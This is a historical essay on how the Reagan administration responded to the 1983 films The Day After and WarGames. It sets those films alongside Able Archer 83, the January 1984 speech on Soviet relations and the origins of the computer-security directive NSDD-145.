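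Overpeck found no credible evidence for rumours that the White House had pressed ABC to cancel the film, and attributes its postponement from May to November to unfinished special effects. Reagan's staff were also suspicious of the November date. On 18 November Keyworth warned Meese that the film would open in thirty West German cinemas on 2 December, and that its distributor hoped to change the West German government's mind about the American missiles. The first missiles arrived before the film opened there.

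Reagan mentioned the plan in his diary that day, in the same entry where he called the film propaganda. Shultz, his secretary of state, was to appear on ABC right after the broadcast, and Reagan wrote that "we're going to take it over". This was close to what Hopkins had recommended.

American officials seem to have handled a more recent film differently. In *A House of Dynamite*, directed by Kathryn Bigelow for Netflix, a single missile of unknown origin flies towards Chicago, and American interceptors fail to stop it. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported on an internal memo in which the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the film's figures for how often interceptors work and cited their success in tests. The comparison is loose because it relies on a press report of an internal document. If the report is right, the agency chose the technical argument that Hopkins had advised against.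 It also had more reason to, because the film made a specific claim about weapons the United States had, whereas SDI in 1983 was a speech and some research.

### The broadcast and the panel

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, five times what the White House had planned for. It was seen in 46 per cent of American households with a television, and in 62 per cent of those with a set switched on at the time. Overpeck thinks that the controversy attracted many of the viewers.

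The freeze movement had done much to create that controversy. Its main organisations sent local groups kits for viewing parties and a manual for speaking to the press. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue", said Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of anti-nuclear doctors, placed its members on more than 150 television and more than 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast. ABC refused to sell airtime during the film, or for 48 hours afterwards, to a group that wanted to advertise a telephone number for anti-nuclear information.

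ABC and the White House arranged a discussion on *Viewpoint*, a live programme that followed the film, which gave the administration free airtime. The host, Ted Koppel, suggested that viewers look out of the window to see that everything was still there. He then interviewed Shultz, who called the film a "vivid, dramatic portrayal of the fact that nuclear war is simply not acceptable". Shultz said that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them, and that Reagan wanted fewer of them.

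Not everyone found him reassuring. MERIP's *From the Editors* (1983), an editorial in a left-wing magazine on the Middle East, described his "groggy speech and ashen demeanor" and said he looked as if he had just stepped off the film's set. The editors were hostile to the administration, but their description suggests that even a well-prepared message could come across badly.

The panelists were Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and Brent Scowcroft, who had all served earlier presidents, the conservative columnist William F. Buckley, Carl Sagan, and the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel. No one represented the freeze movement. Kissinger called the film "simple-minded" and warned that nuclear war would become more likely if the Soviet Union thought Americans had disarmed psychologically. McNamara, who had helped devise mutual assured destruction as secretary of defense, also defended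 deterrence. Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with petrol, each worrying about who had more matches. Wiesel admitted that he knew nothing of strategy and said he was afraid, particularly of small countries that might get the bomb.

Members of the studio audience asked questions during the last third of the programme. Several had taken notes, and Overpeck found them calm and well informed. They did not show the hysteria that Rusher had predicted, or seem newly won over to the nuclear freeze movement.

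In his diary entry for the day of the broadcast, Reagan wrote about missing his wife, an Israeli air raid in Lebanon, and watching Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood* that afternoon, but he didn't mention *The Day After*. Two days later he told reporters that the film was "well-handled" but "didn't say anything we didn't already know", and that the horror of nuclear war was the reason for his policy.

### Whether viewers changed their minds

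William Adams of George Washington University and his students ran a national telephone survey on the night of the broadcast. They interviewed 928 people, roughly half just before the film and the rest just after it. Their later article, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), reports no change in views on defence or nuclear war. The one shift they found, which surprised them, was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect in which people became more favourable to Reagan. The team also counted messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new anti-nuclear movement.

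Adams's team questioned different people before and after the film, with only about 460 in each group, so chance alone could produce a difference of five or six percentage points. The survey could therefore have missed a small change. It also could not detect effects that took longer than an evening to appear, such as those of talking about the film at work the next day.

Other polls, several of them collected in Underwood's dissertation, also found little effect. The *Washington Post* surveyed 1,500 people before and after the broadcast and found little or no effect on Reagan's approval rating or on support for his policies, though its headline reported that support for a freeze had grown slightly. Abt Associates, a research company, polled people in Boston, Kansas City and rural Nebraska in two waves. Sixty per cent of them had watched the film, and Abt found no significant change in how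 likely they thought a nuclear war was or in how they rated their chances of surviving one. In the title of its report, Abt said that the film had not changed people's minds but had got the attention of 100 million Americans.

A cable network with an interactive system called Qube asked 5,500 viewers whether the film had changed their views. Twelve per cent said they now supported arms control, and 6 per cent said they now supported a nuclear build-up. These figures are weak evidence, because the viewers chose to answer and people are poor judges of what has changed their minds. But they suggest that the film moved some viewers in each direction, and that an average would hide some of the change.

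The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found something similar in a 1985 study, which Underwood summarises. Among the most educated viewers, slightly more came to believe that Reagan's policies were leading towards nuclear war. Viewers with no more than a high school education became more supportive of higher defence spending, a tough line towards the Soviet Union and Reagan's handling of foreign affairs.

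Two families interviewed on public television's *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* show how this can happen. Both thought *The Day After* was an argument against deterrence, and each judged it by what they already believed. The Levys, who supported deterrence, dismissed it as propaganda. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, welcomed it as a slap in the face for the complacent.

Overpeck concludes that support for the freeze stayed the same. Support had little room to grow, since a large majority had already backed a freeze in 1982. The film might have made those people care more about it, but most of the polls did not measure that.

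In *Fallout From The Day After*, the psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards, which detects change better than comparing two separate groups. They reported substantial effects on how salient nuclear war was to people, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was. After the film, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less wish to survive one. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak contrast these findings with the published polls, which had concentrated on government policy.

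Many of the changes appeared in both viewers and non-viewers. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity had an effect of its own, which is plausible after weeks of magazine covers and official interviews. The cause is hard to identify, though, because alarming news could also have affected both groups. American missiles arrived in Europe that month, and the Soviets walked out of the INF talks three days after the broadcast.

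Schofield and Pavelchak also found that people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activity, even though they had less faith that it would work. In a study that included 63 undergraduates tested before and after the film, Steyaert (1985) had expected viewers to become less inclined to act, because the film would frighten them without showing them any clear way to remove the threat. His reasoning fits the loss of confidence that Schofield and Pavelchak measured, but not the stated intentions.

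It is harder to find viewers who acted on their intentions. About 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. Counselling hotlines stayed mostly quiet, and there was little need for the doctors who had cleared their schedules for distressed viewers. Six months later some high school students told the *New York Times* that the film had made them want to vote, while another said that he and his friends had considered it a flop. Overpeck accepts that the film did not change nuclear policy, but he nevertheless credits it with drawing many people into marches, meetings and arguments about that policy, which he thinks is what television ought to do in a democracy.

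The film also came after Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and begun to fall, according to Powell, who examined surveys from the 1980s for a master's thesis at the University of Chicago.

### Pressure or cover

Hänni concludes that the White House campaign worked by moving the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to how to prevent one, where conservatives had strong arguments for military strength. The *Viewpoint* discussion supports him, since Shultz and most of the panel spent their time on deterrence. Press coverage also supports him. A reviewer in *Time* complained that the film had offered little substantive information, and Henry Hyde, a Republican congressman, criticised it in the *Chicago Tribune* for ignoring how to prevent a war, much as Gergen had.

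It is unclear whether the campaign affected public opinion, because no survey compared viewers who had heard the administration's case with viewers who had not. Opinion on policy barely moved, but it might have stayed the same without the campaign, since viewers like the Levys and the Bartons did not need an official to tell them what to think. Shultz's appearance may have contributed to the rise in support for Reagan, or the rise may reflect the usual tendency to support a president when people feel threatened.

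The opposing view is more common among journalists. In the CNN article *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, Brian Lowry writes that the film "almost surely" helped hasten the end of the Cold War. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has called it a turning point for foreign policy. The best evidence that the film influenced policy through the public is the size of its audience, the alarm in the White House, and Schofield and Pavelchak's finding that nuclear war became more salient to viewers.

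The alarm did not last long. The *Post* published its poll on 23 November, Abt dated its report the 25th, and Adams's university sent Gergen its results under a heading about "no fallout" from the film. Within days, Reagan's staff had good reason to think that the broadcast had done him no harm. It seems less likely that the film put pressure on Reagan to negotiate, because the people whose job was to measure that pressure could not find it.

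Craig's idea that the film gave Reagan political cover to negotiate holds up better against this, because a public that was thinking more about nuclear war while still trusting Reagan would have been ideal for that. But in the White House files that Underwood and Hopkins's memo bring to light, nobody drew that conclusion. Officials saw the film as a threat to existing policy or a chance to promote that policy.

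They did see some use for it in the coming election. White House telephone operators worked from a script that night, recorded in the Reagan Library's call sheet *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983). They asked callers whether Reagan was "on the right track in trying to reduce nuclear weapons", and about half of the 596 callers said yes. The result is worthless as a measure of public opinion because the question was leading and the group was tiny and self-selected. But Richard Wirthlin, Reagan's pollster, reported the results to Gergen, and Underwood connects them with the 1984 campaign's presentation of Reagan as a peacemaker.

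## The war-plan briefing, Able Archer and the speech of January 1984

On 16 January 1984, fourteen weeks after he watched *The Day After*, Reagan gave a conciliatory televised speech about the Soviet Union. In the months before the speech, a Soviet fighter had shot down an airliner, NATO had rehearsed a nuclear war while Soviet aircraft stood on alert, and Reagan's defense secretary had briefed him on the American plan for fighting one. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that these events and the film together turned him from confrontation to dialogue. If she is right, the film was one of several shocks that influenced policy, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed.

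### The Korean airliner

On 1 September 1983 Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed over Soviet territory on its way to Seoul, and a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Reagan called this a "crime against humanity" on television four days later, but his actions were milder. He demanded an apology and compensation and kept an existing ban on flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot. Some conservatives wanted him to recall his arms negotiators, but he did not. His National Security Planning Group, a small group that handled the most sensitive questions, discussed the airliner on 3 September and START on 29 September, according to the list of its meetings in the Reagan Library's *Executive Secretariat, NSC*.

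In his memoir, Reagan wrote that if a Soviet pilot could mistake an airliner for a military plane, a Soviet officer close to a nuclear button could make a far worse mistake. This fits Fischer's argument, but in September 1983 Reagan had described the shooting down of the airliner as deliberate brutality. Within weeks, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet air defences had probably not known the plane was civilian.

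The Soviet leadership also hardened. On 28 September Andropov said that recent events had dispelled any illusion that the Reagan administration's policy might improve.

### What NATO rehearsed and what Soviet forces did

NATO held Able Archer 83, a command post exercise in which headquarters exchanged messages and no troops took part, from 7 to 11 November. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones 2013), a collection of declassified records, reproduces NATO's summary of the scenario. "Orange", a thinly disguised Soviet bloc, attacks "Blue" (NATO) and uses chemical weapons. Blue loses ground, and its supreme commander asks for permission to use nuclear weapons against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. When the first strikes fail to stop Orange, Blue uses more nuclear weapons on the last morning of the exercise.

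NATO ran this exercise every year, but the 1983 version included changes that Soviet listeners could detect. NATO had changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years its forces had started the exercise on general alert, but this time messages moved them there in stages from normal readiness, as might happen in a real crisis. Some staff moved to an alternate war headquarters and wore gas masks. Officers several times mistakenly called B-52 flights "strikes", which worried the American air force afterwards. The exercise also came at the end of a larger series in which 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. However, NATO's summary records less nuclear play than in previous years.

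The fullest account of the Soviet response is a report of February 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the president. State Department historians quote it at length in an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the department's official documentary history, though censors have removed many lines. The Board found that Soviet forces and intelligence services took these steps:

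- They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers.
- On 8 or 9 November, Moscow ordered KGB stations in western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. Since 1981 the KGB had run an operation called RYaN, from the Russian for a nuclear missile attack, to look for signs that the West was about to strike.
- From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
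- Parts of at least two air armies went on alert before the exercise began. Crews stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock, and helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

Soviet air units in East Germany resumed normal flying on 11 November. That day Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, told senior officers in Moscow that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares".

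### Whether it was nearly a war

The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer worried the Soviets at first, but it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise. Its reasons were that relations were at their worst in twenty years, that Andropov was gravely ill, and that the Soviet bloc's own exercises always assumed NATO would attack in this way. American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation, but the Board doubted it would have detected one. The Board's strongest warning was that the situation "could have been extremely dangerous" if coincidence or bad intelligence had led Soviet commanders to mistake the exercise for a real attack, a condition that popular accounts often omit.

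The historian Simon Miles argues the opposite in his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Using records from the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, he says the Soviet bloc knew Able Archer was coming, followed it as an exercise, and did not take it for the start of an attack. He also argues that the KGB was still building up RYaN in 1983, and that later writers have mistaken a plan for a working warning system.

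Some of those who would have known about a near-war do not remember one. NATO's historian interviewed senior participants in 2006 and none recalled a war scare, but this is weak evidence because they would not have seen the intelligence. Soviet recollections are stronger evidence. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer of the Soviet general staff at the time, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer, though he said the larger autumn manoeuvres were the most dangerous of NATO's exercises. According to the Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*, Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, recalled celebrating the anniversary of the October Revolution as usual and knowing nothing of an alert.

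Miles makes a strong case against the claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched a war, but he explains less well why air units in East Germany and Poland readied nuclear weapons. The units could have done so as a precaution, without Soviet leaders expecting an attack. The Soviet military records that might settle this remain closed. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in 1983, takes a middle position that fits most of the evidence. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, quotes him as concluding, "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf". He thought they might not have expected an attack that November but did believe the situation was very dangerous.

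### When news of Soviet fear reached Washington

Reagan's decisions could reflect only what he knew at the time, and in January 1984 Washington knew much less about the Soviet alert than it does now. The Board found that American analysts did not learn the extent of the air alert until two weeks after the exercise. Some had thought the halt in flying was part of the Revolution holiday. Oleg Gordievsky, a spy for British intelligence in the KGB, reported on RYaN, and the American government reviewed the episode in detail only after the British raised their concerns.

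| Date | Document | What its authors reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 1983 | *National Intelligence Daily* | Some information about the Soviet alert |
| 16 November 1983 | Memo from McFarlane, the national security adviser, to Reagan | Recent visitors had found great anxiety in the Soviet Union |
| 13 December 1983 | Memo to McFarlane from Jack Matlock, his Soviet specialist | An American academic's account of Soviet policy |
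| 30 December 1983 | CIA analysis | Moscow did not expect a clash soon and was playing up the danger |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan's speech | |
| 18 May 1984 | Special National Intelligence Estimate | The alert was real, but Soviet leaders did not fear imminent war |
| 19 June 1984 | Memo to Reagan from William Casey, head of the CIA | Costly military steps suggested that some of the fear was genuine |
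| 15 February 1990 | Advisory Board's report | Soviet commanders may have seriously feared an attack |

The State Department's historians found no document apart from the *National Intelligence Daily* that informed Reagan or his senior officials of the alert at the time. But McFarlane said in a 2009 interview, cited by the National Security Archive (2013), that the Soviet reaction was on Reagan's mind during his trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that he and Reagan discussed it several times, including on Air Force One. He was speaking 26 years later and may have mixed up these conversations with later ones, since analysts had not yet pieced together the alert when the trip took place.

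Reagan could have learned that Soviet people were frightened without hearing about Able Archer. McFarlane's memo of 16 November concerned ways of communicating with Moscow. Matlock heard from two sources that relations had become dangerous and that Soviet officials were "literally obsessed by fear of war". The National Security Archive (2014) lists his December memo among its papers on the war scare. These reports concerned a general mood, which Soviet propaganda was encouraging in order to stop NATO's missiles. In December, CIA analysts mentioned a visitor's impression of an "obsessive fear of war" but still concluded that Moscow was exaggerating the danger for political ends.

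### Reagan's diary for 18 November

On 16 November Reagan and Shultz discussed setting up a "pipe line outside the bureaucracy" for direct contact with the Soviets. Two days later they talked about gathering a small group of Soviet specialists to help. In his diary entry on the second conversation, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them, without being "in any way soft on them", that nobody in America intended to attack. He added, "What the h--l have they got that anyone would want."

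Many writers treat this remark as Reagan's response to Able Archer. A Bangor Daily News editorial (2013), for instance, claimed that the war scare convinced him that Soviet leaders feared the West more than he had realised. Foreign Relations of the United States describes the cause of the remark as unclear and allows that the timing may be a coincidence. McFarlane's memo, dated two days before the remark, is a more likely source than the military intelligence because it was addressed to Reagan, reported Soviet anxiety, and dealt with the subject he and Shultz were discussing.

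The remark shows that Reagan had begun to consider how American actions looked from Moscow. But he found the Soviet fear absurd, and the remark does not show that he thought his own policies had given grounds for it.

Later in the same entry, Reagan recorded "a most sobering experience" in the Situation Room, where Caspar Weinberger, his defense secretary, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on "our complete plan in the event of a nuclear attack". The diary dates the briefing to 18 November, though histories often put it in late October. The White House log has Reagan in the Situation Room twice that day. The session from 2.06 to 2.59 p.m., straight after his talk with Shultz, fits the order of the diary better, but the log does not give its subject. A Reagan Library folder titled *SIOP [Single Integrated Operational Plan] Briefing* covers papers up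 to November 1983, which is consistent with the later date.

Reagan seems to have written about the briefing within a little over four hours. In the entry he expected to visit Congress later that day, then added that its leaders had phoned to say goodbye instead. The log records his first call with them at 7.19 that evening.

The details of Weinberger and Vessey's briefing are still secret. Reagan noted that the chiefs had worked on the plan for two years "in reply to my request in Oct. 1981". That month he had signed NSDD 13, a directive on how the United States would use its nuclear weapons. *Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) Revision* (Vessey, 1983), written to Weinberger on 26 September 1983, reports that officers had revised the handbook that guides a president through a nuclear decision to match a new version of the plan. The briefing that sobered Reagan therefore described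 a plan he had ordered himself, and he did not write that he wanted to change it.

According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, Reagan had almost certainly already received a full war-plan briefing on 26 February 1982, three days before the exercise that Reed described. The outline for that session gave an estimate of 80 million American deaths from a massive Soviet attack if there were no civil defence. It also covered warning times, about 25 minutes for land-based missiles and far less for missiles from submarines. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* instead reported that his first war-plan briefing came at about the time of Able Archer, which would make the shock greater.

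The outline does not discuss what nuclear weapons do to people or cities. The Archive's researchers also point out that American target planners traditionally counted the damage from blast and neglected fire and radiation, so the figures may well have been too low. A president could learn more about what surviving a nuclear attack would be like from *The Day After* than from this kind of briefing. But the briefing was more credible and concerned a decision he alone might have to make.

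Weinberger and Vessey had played in a Pentagon war game, Proud Prophet, in mid-1983. According to Paul Bracken, a specialist in nuclear strategy, they followed standard policies and the game ended in a nuclear war whose first exchanges killed half a billion people. He argues that the game sobered the administration. Nobody has established whether Weinberger told Reagan about it.

### The speech of 16 January 1984

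Shultz's small group met over breakfast on 19 November, the day before ABC broadcast the film. Matlock, who took part, writes in his memoir *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2004) that the group agreed the United States should not try to bring down the Soviet system or seek military superiority. He then worked on the speech that presented this approach to the public. The group is a link between Reagan's private conversations of mid-November and the speech.

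Reagan spoke from the White House at ten in the morning, a convenient hour for European audiences. He called 1984 a year of opportunities for peace and said that the common interests of the United States and the Soviet Union came first, above all in avoiding war. He warned that a nuclear conflict "could well be mankind's last". He pointed out that the two countries had never fought each other and saw no reason why they should. He ended by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children and jobs rather than their governments.

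This was close to the reassurance Reagan had wanted to give on 18 November. Ten months before the speech, he had called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world", but he now said that disliking each other's system was no reason to refuse to talk.

Reagan proposed work on three subjects: regional wars, arms reduction, and a better working relationship, including on human rights. He said American negotiators were ready to return to the arms talks, and if the Soviets negotiated in good faith, "we'll meet them halfway". He also repeated his dream of banishing nuclear weapons from the Earth, in words he had used to the Japanese parliament on 11 November, the last day of Able Archer.

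Reagan's offers in the speech were mostly old. He made no new proposal on missile numbers and did not invite Andropov to a summit. He credited America's renewed military strength with making talks possible, and warned that "wars begin when governments believe the price of aggression is cheap". The United States kept deploying the Pershing and cruise missiles that had caused the Soviet walkout, and Reagan had signed the directive setting up the SDI research programme ten days before the speech. His advisers had met on 20 December to discuss Soviet compliance with existing treaties, and a week after the speech he sent Congress a report accusing Moscow of breaking several of them.

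Moscow's first response was hostile. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked American policy at a conference in Stockholm two days later, though he also held a long meeting there with Shultz. In March, Brent Scowcroft, who had been on ABC's panel after the film, carried a letter from Reagan to Moscow, but Chernenko did not receive him. Arms talks did not resume until March 1985. In August 1984 Reagan joked into a live microphone that he had outlawed Russia and that "we begin bombing in five minutes", which suggests that he had not yet consistently adopted the milder tone of his January speech.

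### Fischer's argument

Fischer points out that Reagan gave his speech almost fourteen months before Gorbachev took power, whereas many accounts explain the end of the Cold War by Gorbachev's reforms and Reagan's response to them. She compares the administration's statements before and after the autumn of 1983 and finds that officials stopped dwelling on Soviet wrongdoing and began to stress common interests, misunderstandings, and the risk of an accidental war.

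She argues that Reagan himself drove the change. He had long feared nuclear war but had thought of it as a possible result of Soviet aggression. In her account, the shooting down of the airliner, *The Day After*, the war-plan briefing and the reports about Able Archer convinced him that a war could start by mistake, and that the Soviets might really fear an American attack. He therefore saw an urgent need to talk to the Soviet leaders, whoever they were.

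Reagan's own words support part of this. In his memoir he wrote that he had been surprised to learn that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were "genuinely afraid" of America. His diary for 14 June 1984, which the National Security Archive reproduces, is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. He still thought, "with some good reason", that the Soviets were plotting against the United States, but he added that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to explore this face to face with Chernenko. The idea that the Soviets feared America had therefore lasted seven months and given him a reason to want a summit.

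### Explanations that do not depend on the shocks

The most serious objection to Fischer is that Reagan had begun a quieter approach long before the autumn of 1983. His planning group discussed relations with the Soviet Union on 10 January, and the directive he signed a week later, NSDD 75, listed negotiation among its aims. On 15 February Shultz brought Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, to the White House for a long private talk with Reagan. They discussed a group of Pentecostals who had taken refuge in the American embassy in Moscow, and the Soviet government let them emigrate that summer. In August the two countries signed a new grain agreement.

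In June 1983 Shultz also described to the Senate a policy of combining strength with dialogue, and much of the January speech follows his outline. In July Reagan sent Andropov a handwritten letter, which the State Department has published. His draft had suggested that arms cuts might lead to the elimination of nuclear weapons, but he took this out on the advice of William Clark, his national security adviser. In *Engaging the Evil Empire* (2020), Miles treats such contacts as evidence that Reagan combined public toughness with private diplomacy from early on. Matlock also thought the January speech set out existing policy.

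This evidence largely rules out a reversal of policy, but it is weaker against a narrower version of Fischer's claim. Relations did not improve steadily in 1983. Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech three weeks after seeing Dobrynin, and the shootdown of the airliner halted much of what Shultz had started. By January Reagan was saying in public, and with evident feeling, what he had previously left to letters and his secretary of state. Shultz's diplomacy supplied the content of the January speech, but it does not fully explain Reagan's new interest in Soviet fear.

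Shultz's position had also become stronger. Clark, who distrusted his approach, left for the Interior Department in October, and Reagan's diary gives 18 October as McFarlane's first day in charge of the National Security Council. McFarlane was more willing to work with Shultz and had brought Matlock into the White House that summer as its Soviet specialist. These changes could have produced a milder speech even if Reagan had seen and heard nothing alarming.

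Reagan himself gave the arms build-up as his reason, saying in the speech that the United States was in its strongest position in years to establish a working relationship with Moscow. His policy from the start had been to build up first and negotiate afterwards. In 1982 he had signed a directive, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, that put modernising the nuclear forces first and called for the ability to "sustain protracted nuclear conflict". The build-up was far from complete in January 1984, since neither the MX missile nor the B-1 bomber had entered service. But Congress had paid for much of it, and NATO had begun deploying its missiles despite the protests, so he could offer talks without appearing to give way. This explains why he felt able to speak then, but not why he wrote about Soviet paranoia in a private diary.

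The election explains the timing at least as well. Reagan announced that he would run again on 29 January, thirteen days after the speech. According to the White House log, he had met Stuart Spencer, who had worked on his earlier campaigns, and Wirthlin, his pollster, on 1 November. Voters trusted Reagan more on defence than on keeping the peace, and Democrats could point out that he had not met a Soviet leader. But he wrote the diary entries of November and June in private, and a president concerned only with votes would not have needed a secret channel to Moscow.

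Reagan went on negotiating after he won re-election. Minutes of a meeting on 17 December 1984, quoted in a War on the Rocks article, record his goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The article, whose author became convinced that Reagan meant this, dates a clear plan for pursuing it to about the time of that meeting, more than a year after the film.

### How much the film contributed

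The shocks came too close together for their timing to separate their effects on Reagan. He watched the film on 10 October, wrote his diary entry on Soviet fear and the war plan 39 days later, and met the speechwriters' deadline within another two months. The diary entry also mentions the film, between his remark on Soviet paranoia and his description of the briefing, but he did not connect the three.

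*The Day After* leaves open whether either side misread the other, so Reagan could not have learned about Soviet fear from it. His awareness of that fear and his wish to reassure Moscow were the newest parts of his thinking that winter, and he could have got them from McFarlane, Shultz, or travellers back from Moscow. The war-plan briefing has much more in common with the film, since both concern the destruction that would follow an attack, and Reagan compares them on that point in his memoir. But he already believed that nobody could win a nuclear war before he saw the film or received the briefing.

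The Day After may still have prepared Reagan for what he heard in November. Having recently watched its scenes of people dying of radiation sickness, he might have found the briefing on targets more sobering and the reports of Soviet anxiety more urgent. This is plausible, but no record from the time could distinguish the film's effect from that of the briefing alone. The speech would probably have been much the same without the film, because Shultz would still have wanted a channel to Moscow, McFarlane would still have replaced Clark, and Reagan would still have faced an election.

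## WarGames and the 1984 directive on computer security

*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), a *New York Times* article, traces the first American policy on computer security to the evening Reagan watched *WarGames*, another film of 1983. In Kaplan's account, Reagan asked General Vessey whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers, and Vessey reported a week later that the problem was worse than Reagan thought. On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of telecommunications and computers. Records from the time confirm that he saw the film and signed the directive, but the evidence for the conversation that connects them is much weaker.

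### The film and its advisers

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983. Its hero, a high school student played by Matthew Broderick, has his computer dial telephone numbers in search of other computers. He reaches a machine at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada. He mistakes its war simulation for a new computer game and starts to play, and the machine nearly launches a real war before it learns that nobody can win.

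The scriptwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that a military computer would be open to ordinary telephone lines. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much work for the air force, and its press office sent them to Willis Ware, who headed its computer science department. Ware had helped design the software for NORAD's real computer. According to Kaplan, he told them that the system was supposed to be closed, but that some officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

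The writers also visited NORAD. In an oral history in MEL Magazine, they recall NORAD's commander, General Hartinger, complaining that the Defense Department kept pressing him to get humans "out of the loop" to speed up decisions. The film exaggerates this by giving a computer control of the missiles. But Reagan asked about the break-in, and an expert had vouched for that part of the film.

### Reagan's question to Vessey

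The White House log records that Reagan watched "War Games" at Camp David on Saturday 4 June, the day after it opened. He had watched *Return of the Jedi* on Thursday and *The Star Chamber*, a crime thriller, on Friday.

Kaplan dates the question to the following Wednesday, 8 June, when Reagan met 16 members of Congress and his senior national security officials to discuss a new missile and the arms talks. The log records a meeting with congressional leaders from 10.11 to 10.55 that morning, and a White House (1983) memo lists the seven senators and nine representatives who came. According to Kaplan, Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail. Some of the legislators hid smiles, since he had announced SDI less than three months earlier and many people thought that idea was far-fetched too. Then he turned to Vessey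 and asked, "Could something like this really happen?"

The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), an article about Reagan's love of films, describes a similar scene a quarter of a century before Kaplan did. Reagan again puts his cards aside and tells the plot, this time to a group of Democrats in Congress who had voted for the MX missile in return for a promise to pursue arms control. He says, "I don't understand these computers very well, but this young man obviously did". The article dates the meeting "two days later", which would be Monday 6 June. The log lists no arms control meeting with members of Congress that Monday, but it lists two on the Tuesday. Reagan may have told the story more than once, or one of the accounts may describe the wrong meeting.

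The newspaper's account doesn't mention Reagan's question to Vessey or the directive. Its theme is that Reagan took more from films than from his briefing books. The question would have suited that theme, so the writer had probably never heard of it.

The log cannot confirm the question or Vessey's reply, "the problem is much worse than you think," which leaves Kaplan as the source for both. He published his article 33 years after the event. He says he drew on interviews with participants and on Reagan Library documents, but the article doesn't show which of them supports the quoted words. Such accounts can get details wrong. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, for example, Kaplan put the gap between the reply and the directive at ten months.

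Other writers have repeated the story, but those who take it from Kaplan add no evidence. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, which cites his book, calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy and claims of Reagan that it "freaked him out". The *Los Angeles Times* instead describes Reagan's face lighting up as he told the plot.

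Reagan took a briefcase of option papers on arms control to Camp David the weekend he watched *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that nuclear war is unwinnable, so his officials had drawn up the choices before he saw the film. Four days after watching it, when the meeting of 8 June ended, he went to the Rose Garden and announced a revised American position in the START talks. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the film influenced his decision. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2018) argues that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons without changing his mind, which fits what he had been saying since the 1970s.

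### The drafting of the directive

Vessey could reply quickly because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence. Latham had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Latham knew how deeply the NSA had penetrated Soviet communications and expected the Soviet Union to do the same to the United States. Kaplan names him as the main author of the directive.

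A CIA official's note of 7 September 1983 describes a more ordinary beginning for the project. It is the covering note to an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had brought together a small group to rewrite PD-24, President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's meeting with the members of Congress, and the NSA supplied its first draft.

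Neither the note nor the draft mentions the film, Vessey or a question from the president. This is only weak evidence against Kaplan's account, since officials seldom record in a covering note where an idea came from. The documents do show that officials could describe their work as updating a six-year-old policy.

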